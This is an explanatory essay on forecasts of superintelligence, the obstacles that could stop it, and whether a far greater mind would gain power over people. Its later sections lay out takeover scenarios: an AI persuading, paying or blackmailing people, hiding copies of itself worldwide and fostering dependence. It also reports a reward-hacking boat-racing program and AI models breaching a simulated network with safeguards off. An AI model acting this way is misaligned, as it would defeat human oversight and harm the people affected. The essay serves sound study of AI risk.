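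Multiplying probabilities can also produce a very low estimate. If success required ten steps, and each had a 70% chance once the previous ones had succeeded, the chance of completing all ten would be under 3%. A 2023 entry in a forecasting contest used this method, with steps in software, hardware and politics, and put the chance of "transformative" AI by 2043 below 1%. But the contest defined that as AI able to do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less, so an expensive machine far more intelligent than any person wouldn't qualify, even though people would have met a greater intelligence. The estimate also doesn't cover the last 57 years of the century.

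### Earlier forecasts

Forecasters have been wrong about this before. In 1965 Good thought it more likely than not that somebody would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. That year Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do.

Two later forecasts are still open. The science fiction author Vernor Vinge expected the "Singularity", a runaway growth of machine intelligence, between 2005 and 2030 (Smith, 2026, *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*). In 2010 Chalmers put the chance of human-level AI before 2100 at somewhat over one half.

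Good and Simon's failed predictions are a reason to distrust confident dates, especially from people excited by the prospect. More recently, forecasters have tended to expect too little. In spring 2026, a panel of experts predicted how long a software task, on METR's scale, AI could complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year. The median prediction was 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR had measured 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Mythos model. Errors in both directions are a good reason to consider a wide range of dates.

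### Forecasts from 2026

Most current forecasts concern machines that match or somewhat exceed human experts. Very few ask about machines far beyond us.

Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the results of the same spring survey, which defined artificial general intelligence as a commercial system that outperforms nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happened, the median forecasts gave a 25% chance of it happening by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying these by 80% gives overall chances of roughly 20%, 40% and 60% by those dates.

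Superforecasters, who need not be experts on AI, also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047. Their agreement makes it less likely that the experts' answer merely reflects enthusiasm for their own field. Both groups answered before the autumn's mathematical results.

Surveys of AI researchers are sensitive to wording. In a large 2023 survey, the researchers' combined answers gave a 50% chance that unaided machines would outperform humans at every possible task by 2047, but a 50% chance that machines could fully automate every occupation only by 2116. An occupation is a collection of tasks, so the 69-year gap is hard to justify. At least one of the dates must be a poor guide to what the researchers would have said after more thought.

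Several people who follow AI closely brought their forecasts forward in November 2026. After three months inside Anthropic, METR estimated that the company was progressing about twice as fast as it had historically, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) called this very unexpected in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. Even their most aggressive model, less than three months old, had put the chance of so much acceleration from AI by November at under 4%. They now expect an AI system in 2027 that could replace a company's whole human research staff. They give a 35% to 65% chance that machines will outdo top human experts at virtually everything before 2028, if nobody deliberately slows development.

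Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, expects AI to be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in the year, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. His main argument is that AI research suits machines even better than mathematics does. Mathematicians want to understand solutions as well as find them, but an AI company mainly wants methods that improve its models and can use them without knowing why they work.

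The obvious objection to AI improving itself is that somebody has to define "better". In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel answers Cindy Wu, who thinks that turning vague goals into measures a machine can't cheat is most of the work. Patel points to measures that already exist, such as how well a model predicts text it has never seen, or how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game. He adds that methods developed for one task often spread to others. Engineers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, to improve translation, and it turned out to be good at generating images too.

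This is a good answer for abilities that such tests measure, but it is less convincing for judgement about people or politics, which no such test measures. Patel accepts that progress so far has been uneven, and says GPT-6 can solve famous mathematical problems but can't be his video editor.

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, takes a more cautious view in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). He disagrees with Daniel Kokotajlo, one of Lifland's co-authors, about whether AI could improve itself enormously using a fixed supply of chips. Kokotajlo thinks this process will more likely than not produce machines better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil puts the chance at 10% to 20% because he doesn't think there is enough evidence that the feedback would continue for many orders of magnitude. His median date for full automation is 2040.

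Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, sees a one in three chance that, without a slowdown, there will be a superintelligence within a year that could overthrow the government (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and warns against treating full superintelligence that year as the baseline.

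| Forecaster | What the machines could do | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Expert panel | Outperform nine in ten professionals at non-physical work | 80% before 2100; median date 2050 if it happens |
| Erdil | Full automation | Median date 2040 |
| Patel | Match or exceed the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Lifland and colleagues | Outdo top experts at virtually everything | 35% to 65% before 2028, without a deliberate slowdown |
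| Christiano | Overthrow the government | One in three within a year, without a slowdown |

The forecasters disagree sharply about the next five years, but that matters much less over the century. Even if Erdil's date is right and Patel's is ten years too early, there would still be 60 years after full automation for machines to become far more intelligent than us.

That last step needs a probability too. Suppose the panel's 80% is right, and machines that reach its standard have a three in four chance of going far beyond the ablest people by 2100. The chance of a far greater machine intelligence is then 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6. The three in four is a guess, but it seems reasonable because machines would probably have decades left to improve, and because limits that come from learning from people need not apply to every training method. Someone who thought machines were as likely to stall as to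 go far beyond people would get 0.4 instead.

### What could stop it

The panel's 80% already accounts for what Chalmers calls defeaters, obstacles such as a war or a ban, so subtracting the risk of a ban from it would count that risk twice. The forecasts that assume no slowdown leave out one of these obstacles.

War is the most obvious thing that could prevent people from meeting far greater intelligence this century. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) describes a later survey of the same panel, which asked about catastrophes that kill more than 10% of humanity within five years. Assuming rapid AI progress by 2030, the median expert put the chance of such a catastrophe before 2100 at 15% from any cause and 10% from AI. That leaves roughly 5% for nuclear war, natural pandemics and everything else.

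Most of those disasters would probably delay AI research without ending it. The Second World War killed about 3% of the world's population, and governments built some of the first electronic computers to help fight it. Losing 10% would be far worse, but more than seven billion people would survive, along with most of their books and many of their computers. A war that destroyed the chip factories in Taiwan, which make most of the world's most advanced chips, might set the industry back several years. A war would prevent superintelligence until 2100 only if it damaged civilisation so badly that recovery took generations.

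Some catastrophes caused by AI would themselves be encounters with a greater intelligence, so they would not prevent such an encounter. This would be true if a machine far more intelligent than people killed a tenth of humanity.

A more ordinary obstacle is that AI companies could run out of training data, electricity or money. *But won't we run out of data*, from the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book on the dangers of superintelligence, gives two reasons to expect only a delay. First, people learn from much less data than machines do, and a whole human body runs on about 100 watts, so general intelligence doesn't require today's enormous inputs. Second, machines have been getting more efficient. The computation needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, while the leading chips have become about 40% more energy-efficient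 each year. Together, those rates would cut the energy needed for the same result to about a quarter every year, or to about a thousandth in five years.

The human example shows that human-level intelligence can run on few resources, but it doesn't show that far greater intelligence can. The efficiency gains might also slow if money ran out, because researchers found many of them by running large experiments. But investors have abandoned a technology before without stopping it for long. After the crash in internet shares in 2000, the number of people online still rose from about 400 million to about a billion in five years. AI went through "winters" between the 1970s and the 1990s, when funders lost patience, and it could recover from another one or two this century.

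Companies can also hold back their own models. In 2026 Anthropic withheld its Mythos model because of its capabilities, and some of the panel saw this as a sign that AI had become dangerous enough for governments to intervene. But by 12 June the company had released a later model in the series, Mythos 5. A developer can also still use a withheld model internally, and internal use is what speeds up AI research. To keep greater intelligence from arriving at all, every leading company and any new ones would have to stop developing more capable systems.

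Governments could force them to. The *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition, and Sanders and Casar have proposed one for the United States. The panel gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after that survey closed, the U.S. government suspended foreign nationals' access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5. This didn't meet the panel's criterion because both models had already been released, but it shows that a government can act quickly.

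Restricting a release is much easier than banning development everywhere until 2100. If a worldwide ban had a 2% chance of collapsing each year, it would have about a 22% chance of lasting the remaining 74 years. At 1% a year, the chance would be about 48%. Bans can last when few people gain from breaking them. For example, nobody has verified the birth of a cloned human, although scientists cloned a sheep in 1996. But a more intelligent machine could bring its owners great wealth and military power.

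A ban on AI would be easiest to enforce at first, because only a few companies can make the best chips, but it would become harder to enforce as software improved. If the computation needed kept halving every eight months, a project that takes 100,000 chips today would take about three in ten years. A successful ban would therefore have to slow research on algorithms as well as the building of data centres. China would also have to take part, which is why Kokotajlo and Erdil both think the United States should stop antagonising it if a treaty may be necessary.

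A shorter agreement is much more likely, but it would mainly delay any encounter. If a ten-year pause began now and pushed all the panel's dates ten years later, the panel's median would be 2060. Such a pause could be extremely valuable for safety and still leave the chance of an encounter by 2100 almost unchanged.

### Extraterrestrials

People might also meet a greater intelligence that they didn't create. The Milky Way has at least 100 billion stars, and many are billions of years older than the Sun, so it can seem obvious that some intelligence elsewhere is far ahead of ours.

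In 2018, Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord explained why our galaxy may contain no other civilisations, despite its many stars. In their simplified example, nine conditions must hold for a civilisation to arise at a star, and each has an unknown chance between 0 and 0.2. Using the midpoint, 0.1, for all nine gives one civilisation per billion stars, or 100 in a galaxy of 100 billion. Drawing each chance at random from its range instead gives an empty galaxy about 21% of the time, because a few very low chances are enough to make civilisations extremely rare. Using realistic uncertainties and taking into account that nobody has seen any extraterrestrials, they put the probability that we are alone in the galaxy at between 53% and 99.6%.

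Even if other intelligent life exists, distance makes a meeting this century unlikely. In 1974 astronomers sent a radio message from Arecibo in Puerto Rico towards a star cluster about 25,000 light-years away, so a reply can't arrive for about 50,000 years. A message sent today could get a reply by 2100 only from within 37 light-years.

Extraterrestrials might already be on their way. Robin Hanson and his collaborators modelled civilisations that expand through space at a large fraction of the speed of light, and estimated in 2021 that we might meet such a civilisation in 200 million to 2 billion years. If the meeting were equally likely in every century of the next 200 million years, the chance of it happening this century would be about one in two million.

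We are more likely to detect a signal than to receive a visit, because a signal could have left its source long ago. Astronomers have searched since 1960 without a confirmed detection, but according to a 2018 estimate, the fraction searched by then was similar to a hot tub's worth of water out of all the Earth's oceans. If we assume a 1% chance of detecting another civilisation by 2100, given that the galaxy contains one, then the range for the chance that we are alone puts the overall chance of detection between about 0.004% and 0.5%. Even the upper figure would raise the 0.66 probability for the three routes on Earth by less than 0.002.

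If we found an alien intelligence, it would probably be a machine. Susan Schneider argues in Nautilus' *It May Not Feel Like Anything To Be an Alien* (2020) that the greatest intelligences in the universe may be "postbiological", meaning they grew out of civilisations that were once biological. Martin Rees shares this view. Schneider thinks, judging by our own history, that the change may take only a few hundred years. If a civilisation had radio for 300 years before machines took over, and the machines lasted 3 million years, an observer who found it at a random time would have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding the biological stage.

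The reasoning holds if machines usually take over and then last. We can't confirm either point from our own history, because the change hasn't finished here, and we have no other example. Some civilisations might instead enhance their brains with living material, which Schneider also counts as postbiological. In either case, the mind we met would probably be far older than human civilisation, and we would have little reason to expect its intelligence to be near ours.

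### The argument that superintelligence will never exist

An unusual argument on the other side relies not on engineering but on anthropic reasoning, which draws conclusions from the fact that one is a particular kind of observer. Pereira (2017), in *An Anthropic Argument against the Future Existence of Superintelligent Artificial Intelligence*, argues that if superintelligent machines were ever going to exist, we should be surprised to find ourselves human.

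He starts from Nick Bostrom's self-sampling assumption, under which you should reason as if you were a random sample from all relevant observers. If 95% of people had one version of a gene and you didn't know which version you had, you would think it 95% likely that you had the common one. The philosopher John Leslie extended such reasoning across time. In his example, three people receive an emerald in one century, and 5,000 receive one in a later century. Someone who has an emerald but doesn't know which century it is should bet on the later one, since if everyone with an emerald did so, 5,000 would win and three would lose.

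Animals are a problem for this assumption, because they vastly outnumber us. A random conscious creature would hardly ever be human. Pereira therefore weights observers by how much conscious experience they have, so that one person counts for more than one mouse. The argument is then:

1. If we create one superintelligent machine, many will follow.
2. If there are many, they will have most of the conscious experience that ever exists.
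3. We should expect our own experience to be fairly typical, so such machines probably don't have most of it.
4. We will therefore probably not create one.

If the assumptions are right, finding yourself human greatly lowers the chance of superintelligence. Suppose you begin with a 50% chance of a future in which machines have 99.99% of all experience, and a 50% chance of a future without those machines, in which humans have half of all experience. A random piece of experience would be human with a probability of 0.0001 in the first future and 0.5 in the second. Finding yourself human is therefore 5,000 times as likely if the machines never exist, so the chance of superintelligence falls from 50% to 0.02%.

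One weakness is that the weights have to make humans typical, and it isn't clear that any principled weights do. If we weight by number of neurons, which seems a natural choice, ants outweigh us about seven to one. Humanity's eight billion brains contain about 7 × 10²⁰ neurons, while the world's roughly 20 quadrillion ants, with about 250,000 neurons each, have 5 × 10²¹. Pereira admits it is an open question whether humans have enough consciousness in total, and suggests that a future measure of consciousness could settle it.

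The emerald example also differs from our situation because Leslie's experiment fixes in advance that 5,000 people will receive emeralds later, whereas Pereira wants to find out whether the later minds will exist. Someone in ancient Athens could have used the same reasoning to conclude that humanity was unlikely ever to number in the billions, and would have been wrong. Pereira could reply that most people who reason this way over the whole of history will be right, but that is true only if history doesn't go on to contain vastly more minds, which is the question at issue.

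Under a rival rule, the self-indication assumption, your existence is evidence for theories in which more observers exist. If both futures in the example contain the same amount of human experience, the one with machines contains 5,000 times as much experience in total. The rival rule therefore makes that future 5,000 times as likely to begin with, which exactly cancels Pereira's effect and returns the chance to 50%. This rule has its own odd results, since it favours theories with huge populations even when there is little other evidence for them. But as long as neither rule is clearly right, an argument that depends entirely on choosing one can't justify much confidence.

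Even someone who accepts Pereira's rule can avoid most of his conclusion if the machines might not be conscious. John Searle argued that a computer only manipulates symbols and understands nothing. Pereira replies that individual neurons don't understand anything either. But a superintelligence could lack consciousness for other reasons. Schneider suggests that consciousness may be useful mainly for learning unfamiliar tasks slowly and with effort, and that a mind that had mastered everything might be more efficient without it.

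Suppose the initial chance of superintelligence is 50%, split equally between conscious and unconscious machines of equal ability. Pereira's argument almost rules out the conscious machines, but it doesn't count against the unconscious ones, because they have no experience that could make ours untypical. The chance of superintelligence therefore falls only to about 33%.

Pereira offers his argument as a reason to lower the probability, and he accepts that it doesn't identify a particular obstacle. Civilisations might destroy themselves first, or superintelligence might be much harder to build than people think. People can examine the evidence for either obstacle directly, by looking at the risk of war and the progress of machines. That evidence deserves more weight than a disputed rule about which observer one should expect to be.

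## Would a far more intelligent mind have power over people?

A far more intelligent mind would threaten people mainly if its intelligence gave it power, meaning the ability to change the world as it wants even when others resist. A mind that could solve any equation but couldn't affect anything outside itself would pose little danger.

Researchers who study global catastrophes care about this because a loss of power could be permanent. Nautilus' *Superintelligent, Amoral, and Out of Control* (2020), an excerpt from Toby Ord's book *The Precipice*, discusses existential risks, which threaten to destroy humanity's long-term potential. Extinction would do that, and so would a future in which people survived but no longer decided anything important. Survivors can rebuild after most wars and epidemics, but many people who worry about superintelligence think nobody could recover from losing control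 to one. According to *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), they expect it would stop people from replacing it or changing its goals.

### The gorilla argument

About ten million years ago, the ancestors of modern gorillas gave rise to the lineage that led to humans. According to the Taipei Times (2024), humans then developed much bigger brains and came to dominate the world, while gorillas became marginal. The computer scientist Stuart Russell calls the worry that machines could likewise come to dominate humans the "gorilla problem". Richard Ngo, in *AGI safety from first principles* (2020), calls it the "second species" argument, because humanity might become only the second most powerful "species" on Earth.

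AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk* sets out the reasoning in steps. The version below adds a fourth step, because people could lose power without coming to harm.

| Step | What it assumes |
|---|---|
| 1. Humans dominate other apes because they have greater cognitive abilities. | Brains matter more than hands, numbers or accumulated knowledge. |
| 2. A mind as far above us as we are above gorillas could therefore dominate us. | The same cause would work against people, who can see the danger coming and have tools of their own. |
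| 3. Such a mind will probably exist. | Machines won't stall near the human level, and nobody will stop their development. |
| 4. It would use its power in ways that are terrible for people. | Its goals would conflict with ours, or it wouldn't care about us. |

The fourth step doesn't follow from the others. A 1981 census found about 250 gorillas in the Virunga mountains of central Africa, and one in 2015–16 found 604. The gorillas recovered because people decided to protect them, but they had no say in that decision, and people could have decided otherwise.

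The first step is too vague. AI Impacts points out that elephants are much more intelligent than moths but don't seem to dominate them, and that a calculator is better than anyone at sums but has no power. The argument depends on particular abilities, such as planning, persuading others and anticipating what an opponent will do. Nick Bostrom, whom AI Impacts quotes, asks why chimpanzees or Neanderthals never switched humanity off, although they had reasons to. He answers that people foresee threats and plan around them, and that a superintelligence would do this much better.

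A machine wouldn't need a body to gain power. Ord observes that Hitler, Stalin and Genghis Khan won by using words to get millions of others to fight for them, not by being physically strong. A machine could likewise persuade, pay or blackmail people into acting for it. If it had also hidden copies of itself on computers around the world, it would be like a rich criminal organisation that the police could never quite eradicate. The dictators make it plausible that a mind could gain power through words alone, but they are weak evidence that intelligence gives power, since plenty of people at least as clever as Stalin never ruled anything.

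Joe Carlsmith calls the second species argument "very far from airtight" but uses it when he has only two sentences to explain the risk. That seems about right, because the argument gives a reason to worry but doesn't support its most disputed steps.

### Did brains make humans dominant?

*AI risk*, an essay on LessWrong, compares a few hundred thousand chimpanzees, who have basic wooden tools, with several billion people, who have heavy industry. It attributes the difference to the extra neurons in the human brain. In *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, the philosopher Magnus Vinding (2020) argues that this explanation gets the history wrong.

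In *Why Altruists Should Perhaps Not Prioritize Artificial Intelligence*, a reply to Lukas Gloor, Vinding argues that brainpower alone doesn't bring dominance. He notes that long-finned pilot whales have more than twice as many neurons in the neocortex as we do. He accepts that individual humans have mental advantages. We can learn language, we are strongly inclined to learn from one another, and we cooperate well within our own groups. But we also have nimble hands, an upright walk and vocal cords suited to speech. He argues that if everyone lost just one of these advantages, humanity would be almost helpless.

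The late start of farming supports Vinding. Our species is about 300,000 years old, but farming began about 12,000 years ago, so nobody farmed for some 96% of our history. Early humans presumably had roughly the same potential to learn science as we do, but no culture that could teach it to them. Vinding concludes that people became powerful through symbolic language and through technology that each generation improves. He calls both changes "zero-to-one" differences, because they took humans from having none of something to having a lot of it. A later mind could improve our physics, but it couldn't repeat the step from having no physics to having some.

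He is right that culture accounts for much of what humans have achieved, and that a chimpanzee with a slightly better brain would not have built cities. But human brains were also necessary, since chimpanzees raised in human homes don't learn science. And a machine wouldn't have to repeat that cultural development, because it would start with our language, our science and many of our tools.

One group can also dominate another without a zero-to-one difference. In 1532 Francisco Pizarro and fewer than 200 men captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa. Both sides had language, technology and equally capable brains. The Spanish had steel and horses, and they completed the conquest with help from disease, an Inca civil war and local allies. The episode supports Vinding's view that power depends on much more than brains, but makes that view less comforting.

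His chess example has a similar problem. He estimates that the best possible player would be rated about 700 points above the best human, who is about 2,500 points above a beginner. Vinding takes this to suggest that the best people are already fairly close to the limit, and he suspects the same of things we evolved to do well, such as dealing with other people. But a player 700 points behind loses almost every game. If two sides want incompatible things, a lead that looks small on the whole scale may decide which one gets its way.

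Vinding also thinks we could understand a superior mind far better than chimpanzees understand us. He quotes the economist Robin Hanson, who says that goldfish fail to understand people mainly because they can't think abstractly at all. We can, and we could use physics, economics and game theory to learn something about any mind. This gives us an advantage over the gorillas, who never had the chance to discuss whether humans should exist. But it doesn't guarantee that we could resist such a mind, since programmers lose to their own chess programs.

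### Thinking well and getting things done

Vinding's deeper objection is that people use "intelligence" to mean sometimes cognitive ability and sometimes the ability to achieve goals. If everyone woke up tomorrow with an IQ of 200, cars would go no faster and power stations would produce no more electricity. People could design better machines, but most engines and power plants already reach 15% to 40% of the efficiency that physics allows, so their efficiency could double only once or twice more.

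This ambiguity affects the gorilla argument. If intelligence means the ability to achieve goals, the second step is nearly true by definition, because a mind far better at achieving its goals would usually prevail when they conflicted with ours. But the third step is then much harder to establish, since the machine would need factories, energy and allies as well as good ideas. If intelligence means cognitive ability, there is good evidence for the third step, but the second is in doubt. Switching between the two meanings partway through the argument can make both steps look easy to establish.

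Vinding adds that computers can't repair themselves. They depend on mines, factories and technicians all over the world, and he sees little incentive to change this. A machine that got rid of people while it still needed them would soon break down. He doubts that any single machine could overpower a civilisation of people and machines, and thinks Gloor's reasoning doesn't justify putting the chance above about one in a thousand. He says none of this justifies complacency.

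The dependence on people is an important constraint, but it may not last. Companies have reason to build robots that can do repairs, even if nobody sets out to make computers independent of humans. A machine could also gain power while people still maintained it, just as rulers hold power while others grow their food.

### Power and people who use AI

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue for considering power, the ability to modify one's environment, instead of comparing intelligence. Modern people can change the planet's climate because of their knowledge and tools, though they differ little in biology from people who lived before farming. Narayanan and Kapoor count AI among those tools.

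So we shouldn't compare a machine with an unaided person. Narayanan and Kapoor see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people with AI's help. People become more capable as the machines they use improve.

*AI as Normal Technology* also separates a system's capability from its power. A program might be able to run an electrical grid, but it has no power over the grid until somebody connects it. Engineers can monitor what a system does, install circuit breakers that stop it if something goes wrong, and give it access only to what its task requires. A later companion essay, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, describes a long causal chain between an increase in capability and an effect on society, with a chance for people to intervene at each link.

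This usefully corrects the gorilla argument, because no gorilla ever decided how much access to give humans. But competition gives companies and armies a reason to connect their systems quickly and remove checks that slow them down. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens objects that Narayanan and Kapoor move from the claim that effects will arrive gradually to the claim that AI is continuous with past technologies. The first claim could be true without the second, and a slow change can still leave people with little control.

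Whether people gain power as their tools improve also depends on who makes the decisions. In 2005 two American amateurs with ordinary computers won a chess tournament that allowed any combination of people and machines. Today a person who overrules a top chess program usually makes the move worse. The human partner still chooses to play and wants to win, but contributes almost nothing to the choice of moves. If machines came to make most decisions in government or business this way, people would keep their power only as long as the machines kept working toward what people wanted.

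Narayanan (2026) allows for an exception in *What will be left for us to work on?*, where he defends the framework "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", such as one that results from AI improving itself. He hopes for a "co-superintelligence" of humans and AI. The dispute is therefore partly about whether machines will become far more intelligent than people, and Narayanan and Kapoor's view is most convincing for the period before they do.

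### How machines could turn skill into power

If cooperation and tools made humans powerful, machines could become powerful in the same way. A trained program can use other software as easily as a person uses a hammer, and its owner can copy it in minutes. A million copies running around the clock would work 168 million hours a week, as much as 4.2 million people with 40-hour jobs. The AI risk essay describes a hypothetical committee of such copies, each trained to excel at something different.

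Copies with shared goals and memories would cooperate more easily than people, but they might also have the same blind spots, so a trick that fooled one could fool them all. They would also need chips and electricity, which people own and can switch off, at least at first.

Skill gives power fastest when the work is entirely digital. Someone who designs a better engine has to wait for a factory to build it, but a program that finds a weakness in another program can exploit it at once, anywhere on the internet. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* that two AI models with their safeguards switched off had, on their own, got through a realistic simulated company network that nobody was actively defending.

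Defenders can use the same models to find weaknesses first, so more skilled machines don't automatically favour attackers. Banks, hospitals and armies all run on computers, and money obtained online can hire people to act in the physical world, so power over computers would bring a great deal of power over other things, though not yet over everything.

Vinding's examples of slow physical work are a much stronger argument against a sudden takeover than against a gradual one. Mining ore and building power stations would take years even with brilliant planning, but a machine could gain influence during those years by being useful. The AI risk essay suggests that a system good at running economies could offer its services until we depended on it completely.

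### Two sources of danger

Warnings about superintelligence combine the idea that a large gap in ability is dangerous in itself with the idea that machines may acquire goals nobody intended. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of debates about AI risk, lists the two separately. It found 14 lines of argument, from 12 speakers, in which a superintelligence with the wrong goals eliminates humanity, and six, from four speakers, in which the gap in intelligence makes AI uncontrollable. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026), a legal paper, similarly separates control from alignment, and notes that licences and penalties work only if someone can enforce them.

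A mind that can outplan us whenever our interests conflict is just as dangerous whether it runs on silicon or neurons, because the danger comes from the gap in intelligence.

The danger from a mind's goals does depend on how the mind came about. Engineers train modern AI systems by rewarding certain behaviour rather than writing out their goals, so a system may learn to pursue something that merely went along with the reward. In 2016 OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game that gave points for hitting targets along the course. Instead of finishing the race, the program drove in circles, hitting the same targets repeatedly, and outscored human players. The program was far less intelligent than a child, and its flaw was harmless because it could affect nothing outside the game.

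More ability makes such flaws more serious. The AI risk essay gives the example of a spam filter whose only goal is to reduce spam. A weak filter deletes messages, but a sufficiently powerful one might shut down the internet. It might understand that nobody wanted this and have no motive to care. The example is deliberately extreme, and today's models learn a good deal from human writing about what people want, but a model could learn this without wanting the same things.

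Danger from unintended goals can start well below the human level. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes it with a simple difference:

*G*(*t*) = *C*_AI(*t*) − *C*_control(*t*)

Here *C*_AI is what AI systems can do that has serious consequences, and *C*_control is the ability of developers, governments and other institutions to understand, monitor and stop those systems. Neither has an agreed unit, so the formula is a way to think about the problem and can't produce a number. It does show that the gap can widen when control gets worse, as well as when machines get better. A widening gap doesn't prove that a catastrophe is coming, but even limited systems can be hard to control if people use enough of them or let them make important decisions. For example, if 1,000 separate systems each had a 0.1% chance per year of a serious failure, and the failures were independent, the chance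 of at least one in a year would be about 63%.

The two dangers affect different kinds of mind.

| Kind of mind | Danger from the gap in ability | Danger from goals acquired in training |
|---|---|---|
| **AI below the human level** | Small, except in narrow fields | Yes |
| **AI far beyond people** | Yes | Yes |
| **Enhanced person** | Yes, but power would grow slowly | No |
| **Emulation** | Yes, through speed and copies | Only if engineers retrain or edit it |
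| **Extraterrestrial** | Yes, if one came within reach | Not if it evolved; possibly if it is a machine |

An enhanced person would have human emotions and a childhood among other people. That offers a little reassurance about their goals, but tyrants have had both too. Human limits offer better protection, since one person can be in only one place, needs sleep and eventually dies. Unenhanced people would also have about 20 years to notice what was happening while the first enhanced children grew up. A population of enhanced people could still come to dominate everyone else over a few generations, perhaps unintentionally, if they held most of the important jobs.

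An emulation would start with the goals of the person it copied, so the engineers' choice of person would matter a great deal. It would also lack most of the limits on an enhanced person. An ambitious politician who could run as 100,000 copies at high speed might gain enormous power without becoming any wiser. Vinding's reply to Gloor applies here too, because a team of fast emulations couldn't make trucks deliver ore much sooner. Emulations could also become more like other AI over time. Owners would be tempted to edit them to be more obedient or hard-working, and nobody knows how such changes would affect a mind's other goals.

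The gap in intelligence could be largest with extraterrestrials, and people would have had no influence over their goals. If they had evolved, competition and cooperation would probably have shaped those goals, but they still might not care about another species. If they were machines, their makers might have had the same trouble training them that we have training AI. Distance is our main protection, because a signal from another star could affect us only through what people chose to do with it.

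An AI far more intelligent than people would combine both dangers, and solving one would leave the other. Suppose engineers could give machines exactly the goals they intended. A machine designed to look after humanity would still have the kind of power over us that people have over the Virunga gorillas, and we would depend on it to keep using that power well. If engineers designed it to obey its owner instead, the owner could gain that power over everyone else.
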